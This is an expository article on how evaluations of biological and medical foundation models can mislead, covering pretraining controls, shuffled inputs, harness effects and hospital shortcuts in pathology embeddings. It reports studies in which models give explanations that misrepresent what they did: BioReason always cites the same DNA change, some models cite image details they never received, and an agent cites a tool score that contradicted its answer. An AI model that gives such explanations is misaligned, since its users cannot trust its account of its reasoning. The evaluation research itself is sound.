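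Recall of a published answer can't explain the Navier–Stokes solution that OpenAI published on 8 September 2026. The problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

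The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, and OpenAI says those prompts could not have influenced its model.

In this dispute, ideas in the prompts could have entered a model's training data, which would be contamination in the usual sense. Alternatively, people at OpenAI could have heard of a promising method and directed the agents towards it, which would leave no trace in the training data. The agents would then still have had to turn the method into a complete proof, which would be remarkable in itself, but the result would be weaker evidence that they can choose a successful approach without help. Dated records of the training data and of every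 instruction to the agents would help outsiders tell these cases apart.

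## What pretraining and added components contribute to a score

Even when a model beats the right baseline on unfamiliar data under a sound metric, its developers can be wrong about why. They may credit pretraining for accuracy that came from the labelled examples used in fine-tuning, or credit a DNA model for an answer that a language model could work out from a gene's name. Researchers use three controls to find out which part of a system produced the score.

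One control replaces the weights a model learned during pretraining with random numbers. Researchers then fine-tune and test this copy in the same way as the original. If the original scores 90 per cent and the copy 87, pretraining added three points, and the model's design and the labelled examples were enough to reach 87. Another control removes an input or shuffles it, such as the letters of a DNA sequence. If the score stays the same, the model did not need that input to do well on the test. The last control compares an adapted model, such as a language model with extra training on medical text, with the general model its developers started from.

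All three comparisons can mislead. A copy with random weights may need longer training than the original to reach its best performance. Shuffled DNA is unlike any sequence in a real genome, so a lower score may partly reflect how unusual the input is. An adapted model may beat the general one only because the prompts happen to suit it.

### Single-cell models without fine-tuning

The most direct test of pretraining is to evaluate the model without fine-tuning, because the labels used in fine-tuning also teach it something. Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025) tested Geneformer and scGPT this way in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*. They did so partly because biologists exploring a new tissue often don't know which cell types it contains, so they have no labels for fine-tuning.

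The main task was to group cells from five datasets by type, using only each cell's embedding. The simplest alternative described each cell by the measured activity of the 2,000 genes whose activity varied most between cells. Kedzierska and colleagues also tried two established methods, Harmony and scVI, which they fitted to each dataset.

Both foundation models grouped cells less well on average than all three alternatives, although scGPT came first on one set of blood cells. scGPT's pretraining data had included two of the datasets on which it fell behind, so unfamiliar cells can't explain its results on those two.

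A related task was to remove batch effects, the differences between cells that come from the laboratory or the equipment. The 2,000 variable genes scored best on every dataset, partly because the scores were calculated without first compressing the data. Geneformer did worst, and batch effects accounted for more of the variation in its embeddings than in the original measurements.

Kedzierska and colleagues then ran the random-weights control on scGPT, comparing a copy with random weights to three pretrained versions. One was pretrained on 814,000 kidney cells, one on 10.3 million blood and bone marrow cells, and one on 33 million cells from many tissues. All three had a higher median score than the random copy, so pretraining had taught the model something about cell types. But the version pretrained on 33 million cells did slightly worse than the one pretrained on 10.3 million, even on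 tissues other than blood.

Part of the trouble may be that the models had not learned their pretraining task well. When scGPT predicted hidden gene activity without its cell embedding, it did worse than always guessing the average. With the embedding, it did only slightly better than that.

A fine-tuned model can be tested with the same kind of comparison. *A deep dive into single-cell RNA sequencing foundation models*, by Boiarsky and colleagues, compared scBERT and scGPT with logistic regression, which labels a cell from a weighted sum of its genes' activity. According to Cai and colleagues, logistic regression rivalled scBERT at labelling cells by type, the task scBERT's developers had reported. Boiarsky and colleagues also showed that fine-tuning can be sensitive to the settings and to the random numbers it starts from, so one good run is weak evidence.

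The pattern has continued since these early models. Souza and Mehta (2026) report in *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* that careful normalisation and linear methods match or nearly match the best results on several common benchmarks. Their methods even beat foundation models on cell types and organisms absent from the training data, where broad pretraining should have helped most.

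### How the number of labels changes the answer

Defenders of these models can reply that their developers intended them to be fine-tuned. In *Current opinions on large cellular models*, Geneformer's developer says its purpose is to use pretraining to make predictions from limited data. That is a good reason not to judge the model's usefulness by a zero-shot test alone. But the developer also credits Geneformer with gains in zero-shot use, so it was fair to test it that way.

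In *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found some support for the reply. Fine-tuning improved scGPT's removal of batch effects, and leaving out pretraining made it considerably worse. But Harmony did best overall, and scGPT beat it on only 2 of 11 datasets. An earlier version of scGPT, pretrained on less data, also beat the later one on average, much as the blood version beat the larger one in Kedzierska and colleagues' evaluation.

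The number of labelled cells matters a great deal. In *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 foundation models and suspected that some earlier studies had run such models incorrectly. In one experiment, they picked five cell types at random, gave each method one labelled cell of each type, and had it assign other cells to the most similar type. They used six datasets published after October 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training.

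The baseline used the measured gene activity directly, without a model. With one labelled cell per type, it was right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and several foundation models did much better. With five labelled cells per type, the baseline reached 88 per cent and the models' advantage mostly disappeared. Only five of the 13 models consistently beat the baseline across the experiments. After full fine-tuning, most models labelled at least 98 per cent of cells correctly, but a baseline built on principal component analysis did about as well.

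A developer who reported only the 98 per cent would be giving an accurate score that is almost no evidence about pretraining. The result with one label is better evidence for pretraining, and it is relevant in practice because a biologist may have only a handful of identified cells of a rare type. Labels also helped on data that record where each cell sits in a tissue. Without labels, no model beat principal component analysis, but with five labelled examples of each kind of region, most models beat the baseline at telling apart regions of kidney and lung tumours.

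### DNA models with random weights

Vishniakov and colleagues ran the random-weights control on DNA models in *Genomic Foundationless Models* (2026). *Pruning DNA Sequence* (Satter, Islam and Islam, 2026) reports that in that work, models with random weights sometimes matched or beat their pretrained counterparts, and that pretraining added little for models that process DNA one letter at a time. Satter and colleagues' own experiments fit this pattern. Skipping pretraining substantially lowered scores for DNABERT-2 and Nucleotide Transformer, which process DNA in longer pieces. It lowered them less for HyenaDNA, which works letter by letter.

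Karpinsky, Mozziconacci and Delcey (2026), in *DNA Language Models*, show why the control needs a second comparison. They tested DNABERT-2, a transformer (the design behind most language models), and two convolutional networks, U-Net and ConvNova. Convolutional networks are an older design that looks for short local patterns. They fine-tuned each model on 28 datasets, with and without pretraining. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

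| Model | All 28 datasets | Promoters | Human transcription-factor binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2, pretrained | 66.9 | 77.4 | 70.1 |
| DNABERT-2, random weights | 46.0 | 54.3 | 32.9 |
| ConvNova, pretrained | 61.1 | 74.3 | 44.4 |
| ConvNova, random weights | 61.3 | 74.1 | 47.2 |
| U-Net, pretrained | 57.8 | 81.7 | 42.2 |
| U-Net, random weights | 57.5 | 81.2 | 43.9 |

Pretraining raised DNABERT-2's overall score by 21 points, but that put it less than 6 points ahead of ConvNova, which reached 61.3 with no pretraining. On promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to copy a gene, a U-Net that started from random weights beat the pretrained DNABERT-2. Pretraining mostly made up for a weakness of the transformer, which does badly when it learns only from labelled examples.

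The exception is transcription-factor binding, where the task is to predict where proteins that control genes attach to DNA. Neither convolutional network came within 20 points of the pretrained transformer, DNABERT-2. That lead is too large to dismiss, though DNABERT-2 is also a larger model and divides DNA into pieces differently.

Measuring what pretraining contributes also requires a strong baseline without it. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested ordinary convolutional networks on the 18 tasks that the developers of Nucleotide Transformer had used to test their model. For each task, a program chose how wide a stretch of DNA each layer should cover and which training settings to use. These tuned networks averaged 0.761 without pretraining, compared with 0.725 for the best of ten foundation models, a version of Caduceus.

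The same kind of network without this tuning scored 0.694, below Caduceus and several others. Researchers who used the untuned network as their baseline would have credited pretraining with a gain that a few adjustments to the network could exceed. Xu and colleagues took the foundation models' scores from earlier work, and more careful fine-tuning might have improved those models too. They found similar results for satellite images and time-series forecasting. In forecasting, a tuned version of a century-old linear method matched or beat every open foundation model they tried.

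Developers often cite size as a reason for a model's success. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compared 40 DNA models on 100 tasks by feeding each model's embeddings into a logistic regression. Size and average score had a rank correlation of 0.573, where 1 would mean that a larger model always beat a smaller one. The correlation rose to 0.694 when one large model trained only on microbial DNA was excluded.

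Larger models tend to be better, but among the 36 models with suitable training data, Ledneva and colleagues found 25 cases in which a model beat another at least five times its size. MutBERT, with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers), beat a model with 537 million by 0.110. On average, models with over a billion parameters scored only 0.075 higher than those with under 200 million. In two matched comparisons, pretraining on microbes instead of a broader range of species lowered scores by 0.084, so the choice of data mattered about as much as the difference in size. All these comparisons are between pretrained models, so they can't show how well a model without pretraining would have done.

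### Why DNA may be hard to learn from

Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026), in *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, propose entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is, as a reason for the mixed results. When a word is missing from a text, the context usually leaves only a few plausible options, but in DNA the surrounding letters may do little to narrow down the missing ones.

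They trained 15 models with the same design and the same amount of data, five on English text and ten on plant DNA. Each model chose from 4,096 possible tokens, the pieces into which the software cuts a text or sequence. They then measured how far the predictions were from a uniform guess, which gives every token the same probability:

distance from a uniform guess = log₂ 4,096 − H = 12 − H

H is the entropy of the prediction in bits. For text, the distance was more than 10 bits, so H was below 2, which is like choosing between fewer than four equally likely tokens. For DNA cut into pieces of varying length, the distance was about 3 bits, which is like choosing between about 512 tokens. For DNA cut into six-letter pieces, it was less than 1 bit, or more than 2,048 tokens, so even after training these models did barely better than a uniform guess.

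The DNA models also agreed with one another less than the text models did. Within each group, the models had seen the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Rochkoulets and colleagues listed the ten tokens each model treated as most similar to a given token. Two text models shared 54 per cent of these tokens, and two DNA models shared about 40 per cent.

This explains why pretraining on DNA alone might teach a model less than pretraining on text, but it doesn't show that pretraining on DNA teaches nothing. Rochkoulets and colleagues did not connect entropy to scores on practical tasks, and DNABERT-2's 21-point gain still needs an explanation. If the sequence alone carries too little information, adding more information should help. One example from Cai and colleagues is consistent with this. GPN-MSA, which also receives the matching DNA from 100 vertebrate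 genomes, predicts harmful variants better than models that receive only the sequence.

### Models that don't need their biological input

Some newer systems attach a biological foundation model to a language model. BioReason uses DNA embeddings from Evo 2 and text that names the gene and describes its biological pathways to predict which disease a mutation causes. Its accuracy might suggest that the language model is reasoning about DNA.

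Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, shuffled the DNA given to BioReason and left the text unchanged. They tested a version trained by other researchers because BioReason's developers had not released theirs. Accuracy on 1,449 questions was 84.7 per cent with both the real and the shuffled sequences. Shuffling changed 101 answers, so the system did not ignore the DNA entirely. Removing the gene's name lowered accuracy the most.

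Because shuffled DNA is unnatural, Fang and colleagues also paired real DNA from one case with the text from another. BioReason's answer matched the text in 97.9 per cent of these conflicts. For BioReason-Pro, a related system for proteins, the answer matched the text in 99.7 per cent.

The Evo 2 embeddings contained some relevant information that BioReason failed to use. On 165 questions that the text alone did not settle, a simple linear model trained on the embeddings was right 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.8 per cent for a predictor that used only the text. The margin is small, however, and came mainly from questions about a single gene.

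BioReason also writes out its reasoning, beginning with the letter of DNA that changed. The final version gave the same change, T to C, in all 145 answers that Fang and colleagues checked, whatever the DNA contained. A reader would take the stated change as evidence that the system had examined the sequence. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers during training, had raised accuracy from 82.3 to 84.7 per cent without making the system rely more on the DNA.

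The verdict applies only to BioReason's performance on the disease questions. Cai and colleagues describe an experiment in which BioReason's developers removed Evo 2, the DNA model. The language model alone answered 90 per cent of the disease questions correctly, and Evo 2 made little difference. Evo 2 did help when the text didn't reveal the answer. When the task was to decide from the DNA whether a variant was harmful, the language model alone scored 49 per cent and the combined system scored 80 per cent.

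Other systems clearly use their biological inputs. Fang and colleagues found that shuffling the DNA cut ChatNT's accuracy on one task from 98.8 to 50.2 per cent, where guessing gives 50. *Inter-Model Semantic Hub* (2026) connects a DNA model to existing language models without retraining either, and reports that real DNA beat shuffled DNA by 16.7 to 26.1 percentage points on four language models. In the same study, one trained connector gained only 0.8 points from real DNA, so a design that can use an input may still fail to learn to use it.

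How researchers shuffle DNA sequences affects what they can conclude. A completely random shuffle destroys even crude features, such as how often short strings of letters occur. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (2026) instead rearranged each sequence while keeping the count of every six-letter string the same. On a scale where 1 is perfect, scores fell by 0.143 for NTv3, a newer version of Nucleotide Transformer, by 0.063 for HyenaDNA and by 0.024 for DNABERT-2. The drops roughly halved when the researchers retrained the small classifier on shuffled sequences, so about half of the original effect came from the classifier being tested on unfamiliar inputs.

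An extra input can even lower a score. *Lost in Tokenization* (2025) tested GPT-4o and a smaller language model on questions about DNA mutations. Both scored highest with a written description alone, lower with the description and the DNA sequence together, and lowest with the sequence alone.

### Medical versions of general language models

Developers often build medical language models by continuing a general model's training on medical text. Meditron-70B, for example, is Meta's Llama-2-70B with further training on clinical guidelines and research articles. Its score on a medical test reflects both Llama's original training and the added medical training, and only a comparison with Llama can separate their contributions.

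*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), by Jeong and colleagues, compared a range of medical models with the general models they were adapted from. Nearly all of the language models and all of the vision-language models failed to improve consistently on the general models.

Earlier papers had reported gains partly because of how they ran the tests. Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt and worked examples separately for each model and checked whether the differences were statistically significant. They showed that a single fixed prompt, with no such check, can make medical training look more useful than it is. Suppose that a medical model answers 72 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly and its general counterpart 70 per cent. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is

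√(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000) ≈ 0.020,

or 2 percentage points. The lead is no bigger than that, so chance could easily have produced it. A different prompt could reverse it.

The training data can also favour an adapted model. Clinical-Camel-70B's training data included 4,000 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. If it did better than Llama on MedQA, the reason could be practice with that style of question, and the gain might not carry over to tasks that use doctors' notes.

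These results are from 2024, and the general models tested are now far out of date. Current ones contain much more medical knowledge, so extra training may add less, although a hospital's private records could still contain information they lack. A developer has to compare a medical model with the general model it was built from, because a higher score than last year's medical model could just reflect a better starting point.

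### The software around the model

The program that runs a test can change the score. Greco and Rawlik (2025), in *Same model, better performance*, found this with BEND, a benchmark for DNA models. Users set how many processes load the data and how much of it to hold in memory, usually to suit their computer. These settings affected how thoroughly the program shuffled the training examples. They changed the scores of identical models by up to 4 per cent, and also changed which model scored higher.

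The effect can be much larger for frontier models working as agents. An agent's score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model tools, passes the results back to it and controls when it stops.

One example is CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results from a study's code and data. In late 2025, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, who run the benchmark, tested Claude Opus 4.5 with their own harness, and it scored 42 per cent. The older Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 51 per cent with the same harness, so the newer model looked worse. They then ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and it scored 78 per cent. When they checked the grading by hand and corrected its errors, the score rose to 95 per cent.

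The model was the same for both scores, 42 and 78. Using one harness for every model can be unfair because some models happen to suit it better, just as one fixed prompt can favour a medical model. Letting each developer choose a harness gives a better idea of what each system can do, but a difference between two scores may then come from the software. Evaluators can separate the effects of the model and the harness by testing each model with several harnesses. When the purpose is to show that a model can't do something dangerous, a poor harness is a safety problem as well as a source of error.

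The amount of computation affects a score in a similar way. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computation. Both scores are fair, but a reader who sees only the higher one may not realise how much computation it required.

An agent can have a tool without depending on it, just as BioReason may not depend on its DNA input. Cai and colleagues describe an agent with access to AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of DNA variants. When asked which gene explained a variant's effect on cholesterol, the agent named SORT1 and cited AlphaGenome's score as evidence. SORT1 is the right gene, but AlphaGenome had given two other genes higher scores. The agent also reported that the variant reduced the gene's activity, whereas experiments show an increase. The agent may have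 known from the scientific literature that the gene was SORT1. An evaluator could test this by replacing AlphaGenome's output with the output for an unrelated variant and checking whether the agent still named SORT1.

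## Medical models that rely on hospital signatures and question format

A model can depend on its input and still use the wrong part of it. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training and test data but not elsewhere. For example, dermatologists often mark the skin around a suspicious mole in ink before photographing it. A classifier that learns to detect the ink will do well on photographs from their clinics and badly on photographs patients take at home. Removing data leakage doesn't expose the fault, because new patients at the same clinics also have ink on their skin.

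### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

The problem is older than foundation models. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it before outsiders published a large test. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It scored 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At one alert threshold, the model raised an alarm during 18 per cent of stays and missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis.

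Kamran and colleagues (2024) later found a likely shortcut in the same model. It did about as well as guessing when they counted only the predictions it made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Its input includes what doctors have already done, so a high score may partly reflect a doctor's suspicion, which is useless as an early warning.

The health-news outlet STAT reported that Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Researchers built a public test for one common shortcut in the newer pathology foundation models while those models were still entering clinical use.

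### How a hospital leaves its mark

To look for cancer, a laboratory cuts a tissue sample into thin slices, stains them with dyes that turn cell nuclei purple and most other material pink, and scans them. Laboratories use different methods, dyes and scanners, so scans from one hospital may look slightly more purple than scans from another. Software then divides each scan into small square patches, and a foundation model converts each patch into an embedding.

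*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) explains that pretraining rewards a model for capturing whatever recurs in the images. The tint of a hospital's slides recurs just as the shapes of tumour cells do. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD, which took part in a study of 20 pathology models, reports that a slide's hospital can be predicted from the models' embeddings with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy.

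Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted the Phikon-v2 model's embeddings of lymph-node images from five Dutch hospitals. Images from the three hospitals that used the same type of scanner formed a single cloud, and images from the other two, each with a different scanner, formed separate clouds. A clustering program sorted the embeddings into groups that partly matched the hospitals but had no relation to whether the tissue contained cancer.

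Information about the hospital does no harm unless a classifier uses it. Suppose a developer trains a tumour classifier on 500 patches from hospital A, 450 of which show a tumour, and 500 from hospital B, 50 of which do. A classifier that answers "tumour" for every patch from A and "normal" for every patch from B is right 90 per cent of the time. Its accuracy stays at 90 per cent on new patients as long as the hospitals keep the same mix. If each hospital starts sending equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, accuracy falls to 50 per cent, and if the mix reverses, it falls to 10. BIFOLD describes a real error of this kind, in which a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

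### Two robustness indices

A robustness index measures whether biology or the hospital does more to determine which embeddings lie close together. The first one came from de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. They took 2,000 patches, covering five cancer types and five medical centres, from a public archive called The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings, its nearest neighbours, and calculated

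index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre,

with both counts added up over all patches. An index above 1 means that cancer type matters more than the centre. Of the ten foundation models they tested, only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with a score of 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, below its own predecessor, Phikon, at 0.84.

A simple classifier trained on the embeddings identified the centre with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy and the cancer type with 69 to 83 per cent. Phikon-v2's embeddings gave the highest accuracy on both. Their lead on cancer type may therefore come partly from information about the centre, especially since not every centre supplied every cancer type, so knowing the centre narrowed down the possible types.

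De Jong and colleagues also examined the errors of a classifier that labels each patch by copying the labels of its nearest neighbours. When it got the cancer type wrong, they checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. With five centres, 20 per cent should come from the patch's own centre by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95 per cent of the closest misleading neighbours came from that centre.

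A larger team then built PathoROB, a public benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, introduced it). Its index counts only the neighbours that can separate the two influences:

index = S / (S + H)

S is the number of neighbours with the same diagnosis from a different hospital, and H is the number with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. The index runs from 0, where the hospital dominates, to 1, where biology dominates.

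The two indices can give very different values for the same embeddings. Suppose 30 of a patch's 50 neighbours share both its diagnosis and its hospital, 5 share only the diagnosis, 10 share only the hospital, and 5 share neither. The first index is (30 + 5) / (30 + 10) = 0.88, and PathoROB's is 5 / (5 + 10) = 0.33. The 30 neighbours that share both provide no evidence about which influence is stronger, yet they pull the first index towards 1.

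All 20 models that Kömen and colleagues tested showed some weakness. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a related benchmark for prostate cancer, says their scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. It also reports a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data, so models trained on more data tended to be more robust, though there were plenty of exceptions.

### What the index leaves out

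PathoROB's index has its own weakness, which is that it can score two models on different sets of patches. PathoROB's Camelyon dataset contains 20,400 lymph-node patches from two hospitals, with equal numbers of tumour and normal patches from each. The index ignores neighbours that share both a patch's diagnosis and its hospital, and Grisi and colleagues found that most of a patch's nearest neighbours in Camelyon share both. Depending on the model, only 10 to 46 per cent of patches had any neighbour that the index counted.

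Grisi and colleagues propose a margin that exists for every patch:

margin = (h − s) / (h + s)

Here s is the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same diagnosis from another hospital, and h is the average distance to the five nearest with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. If h is 0.3 and s is 0.2, the margin is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. A negative margin means the patches from the same hospital are closer despite their different diagnosis.

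On Camelyon, 13 of 20 pathology models had a positive margin for the typical patch. Virchow2 had one of the two highest typical margins, at 0.20, yet 12.9 per cent of its patches had a margin of zero or below, compared with 99.3 per cent for Hibou-L. Ranking the models by margin gave much the same order as PathoROB's index, with a correlation of 0.95, so the criticism casts more doubt on small differences between scores than on the overall order.

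A good score on either measure is not enough to recommend a model. DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs, scored 0.561 on Camelyon under PathoROB's index, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology models, but it was slightly worse than all 20 at distinguishing tumour from normal tissue.

To check whether the margin predicts real errors, Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which they gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis, from no link to a perfect one. They kept the number of examples the same and tested on balanced data. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy, and the correlations were 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets. The correlations were weaker for hospitals absent from the training data, at 0.64 to 0.85, because accuracy there also depends on how well a classifier generalizes to unfamiliar images.

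Grisi and colleagues also changed how PathoROB measures the loss of accuracy. They divide it by the starting accuracy above guessing, rather than by the whole starting accuracy, for the same reason that metric calibration starts from an uninformative prediction. With two possible answers, guessing gives 50 per cent. A fall from 60 to 50 per cent and a fall from 95 to 79 are both a loss of about 17 per cent of the starting accuracy, but the first classifier has lost all its accuracy above guessing and the second about a third. In a test of four models that represent whole slides of prostate tissue, the average loss on this measure ranged from 6.5 per cent for MOOZY to 24.5 per cent for Prov-GigaPath.

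### Which corrections work

Developers can adjust the colours of the images before the model processes them, correct the embeddings afterwards, or train the model further. Kömen and colleagues found that corrections made without retraining the model considerably reduced the risk of errors but did not eliminate it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that accuracy still dropped across hospitals even with both colour adjustment and corrected embeddings.

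De Jong and colleagues had predicted this difficulty. They wrote that information about the hospital and the biology is probably entangled in the embedding, partly because hospitals treat different kinds of patients, so removing one is likely to distort the other. This was their answer to the possible argument that a foundation model should record every visible difference and leave the user to discard the irrelevant ones.

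Further training has given better results. Filiot and colleagues, who work mainly at the company Waiv, fine-tuned ten pathology models to ignore differences in staining and scanning. Every model's PathoROB index improved, and the average rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The models also improved on average at other tasks, which suggests that the fine-tuning had not removed useful biological information. Their average correlation with measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and their average score on 63 whole-slide tasks, such as predicting mutations and survival, rose from 54.9 to 56.6. A few models did slightly worse on some benchmarks.

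The fine-tuned Phikon-v2 no longer grouped the lymph-node images by hospital and mostly separated cancer from normal tissue. None of the five hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning data, so the model had not simply learned to ignore their particular signatures. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) used heavily altered images to train only a small add-on, and found fewer traces of the source dataset in the embeddings.

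Newer models also score higher on PathoROB. *Atlas 2* (Alber, Milbich and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 5.5 million slides, and *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on about 575,000. Filiot and colleagues made Mascaret by fine-tuning Midnight-12k, which was trained on only 12,000 slides.

| Model | Camelyon (lymph nodes) | TCGA (several organs) | Tolkach (oesophagus) | Average |
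|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.469 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.478 | 0.858 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Virchow2 | 0.806 | 0.822 | 0.955 | 0.861 |
| HERO | 0.836 | 0.884 | 0.956 | 0.892 |
| Mascaret | 0.907 | 0.893 | 0.972 | 0.924 |
| Atlas 2 | 0.940 | 0.879 | 0.964 | 0.928 |

Mascaret nearly matches Atlas 2, so a model doesn't need millions of slides to score well. Training only on TCGA may have helped Midnight-12k on the TCGA test, but it can't explain Mascaret's large gain on Camelyon. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) likewise reports diminishing returns from size, though it also reports that foundation models are more robust than older networks.

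The last three rows of the table come from companies, and Aignostics, which developed Atlas 2, also helped create PathoROB. PathoROB's data are public and developers now compete on it, so they may start tuning models to its index, as teams did with the Virtual Cell Challenge's metrics. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index is only a proxy for accuracy on a clinical task at a new hospital.

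Staining can also still affect the embedding when the index is high. In another test, HERO's developers compared images of the same tissue under different stains. HERO had the best result of the seven models compared, but for the typical pair of slides it placed the matching patch among the ten nearest neighbours only 42 per cent of the time.

### Medical questions without the image

Medical exam questions also contain patterns, such as a familiar set of options or a description that gives away the diagnosis. Evaluators can test whether a language model relies on these patterns by removing or changing part of the question, much as researchers shuffled the DNA given to BioReason.

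Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, ran several such tests on some of the best models at the time. Their first test used two sets of multiple-choice questions that pair a short case description with medical images, one from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and one from the medical journal JAMA. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, no image | JAMA, with image | JAMA, no image |
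|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |

GPT-5 lost less than 4 points on the JAMA questions when the images were removed. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged that most JAMA questions can be solved from the text alone, so answering them without the image is legitimate medical reasoning. The mistake is presenting the JAMA score as evidence that a model can read medical images.

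The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that the clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. Many were little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 answered 66.3 per cent correctly with the image and 37.7 per cent without it. Random guessing would average 20 per cent and, over 175 questions, would rarely land more than about 6 points from that, so the model must have had some other source of information. GPT-4o scored only 3.4 per cent without the image, mostly because it refused to answer. Refusing was arguably the best response, but the scoring counted it as failure.

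To find out what helped GPT-5 answer without the image, Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Its score without the image dropped to 20 per cent, the level of guessing, so the original wrong options had helped it. They may have hinted at the kind of disease in question, or the full set may have triggered recall of a published question. With the image, the same change raised GPT-5's score to 90.9 per cent, as expected when wrong answers become easy to rule out.

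Other results from the study are weaker evidence. When GPT-5 answered without the image, changing the order of the options lowered its score from 37.7 to 32.0 per cent, a difference of ten questions that could be due to chance. With the image, it got eight more questions right after the same change. The study therefore doesn't show that the order of the options matters much when a model has all the information.

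In another variant, the researchers replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", and GPT-5's score without the image rose by 5 points. Removing one of five plausible options raises the success rate of guessing from 20 to 25 per cent, which is enough to explain the gain without the researchers' interpretation that models work by elimination.

Finally, the researchers replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8 to 47.5. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned fixed pairings of images and answers, though they concede that the new images may have been harder to read. The result also counts against the idea that the models ignored the images, because a model that did so would have kept giving the old answers and scored close to zero on the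 questions it had previously answered correctly.

The models' explanations were less reliable than their answers. In some cases, a model chose the right option but justified it with details of an image it had never received.

### Replacing the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 text-only questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". In one question, the original answer was "Reassurance", meaning the patient needed no treatment. A clinician checked each altered question and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 questions and were told to reason step by step.

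All six models did worse on the altered version. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6 to 83.8 per cent and o3-mini from 95.6 to 79.4. Both are trained to reason at length before answering. The other four fell by 26 to 38 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 70B fell the most, from 80.9 to 42.6. The sample is small. DeepSeek-R1's drop amounts to six questions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 19 points. But the drops of more than 25 points are too large to attribute to chance.

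Bedi and colleagues argue that a model which reasons through a case should do equally well on both versions because the medicine hasn't changed, but the altered version is a different task. A model only needs to find the best option to answer the original, whereas in the altered version it has to reject every remaining option, including some that a doctor might consider reasonable. The clinician who checked the altered questions rejected 32 because "none" wasn't clearly right, and a second clinician might have rejected more. Models may also have learned from other exams that "none of the above" is rarely the answer.

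The study tested no doctors or medical students on the altered questions. If their scores had also dropped by 30 points, the altered version would simply be a harder exam, but a drop of only 3 points would point to a weakness in the models that people don't share.

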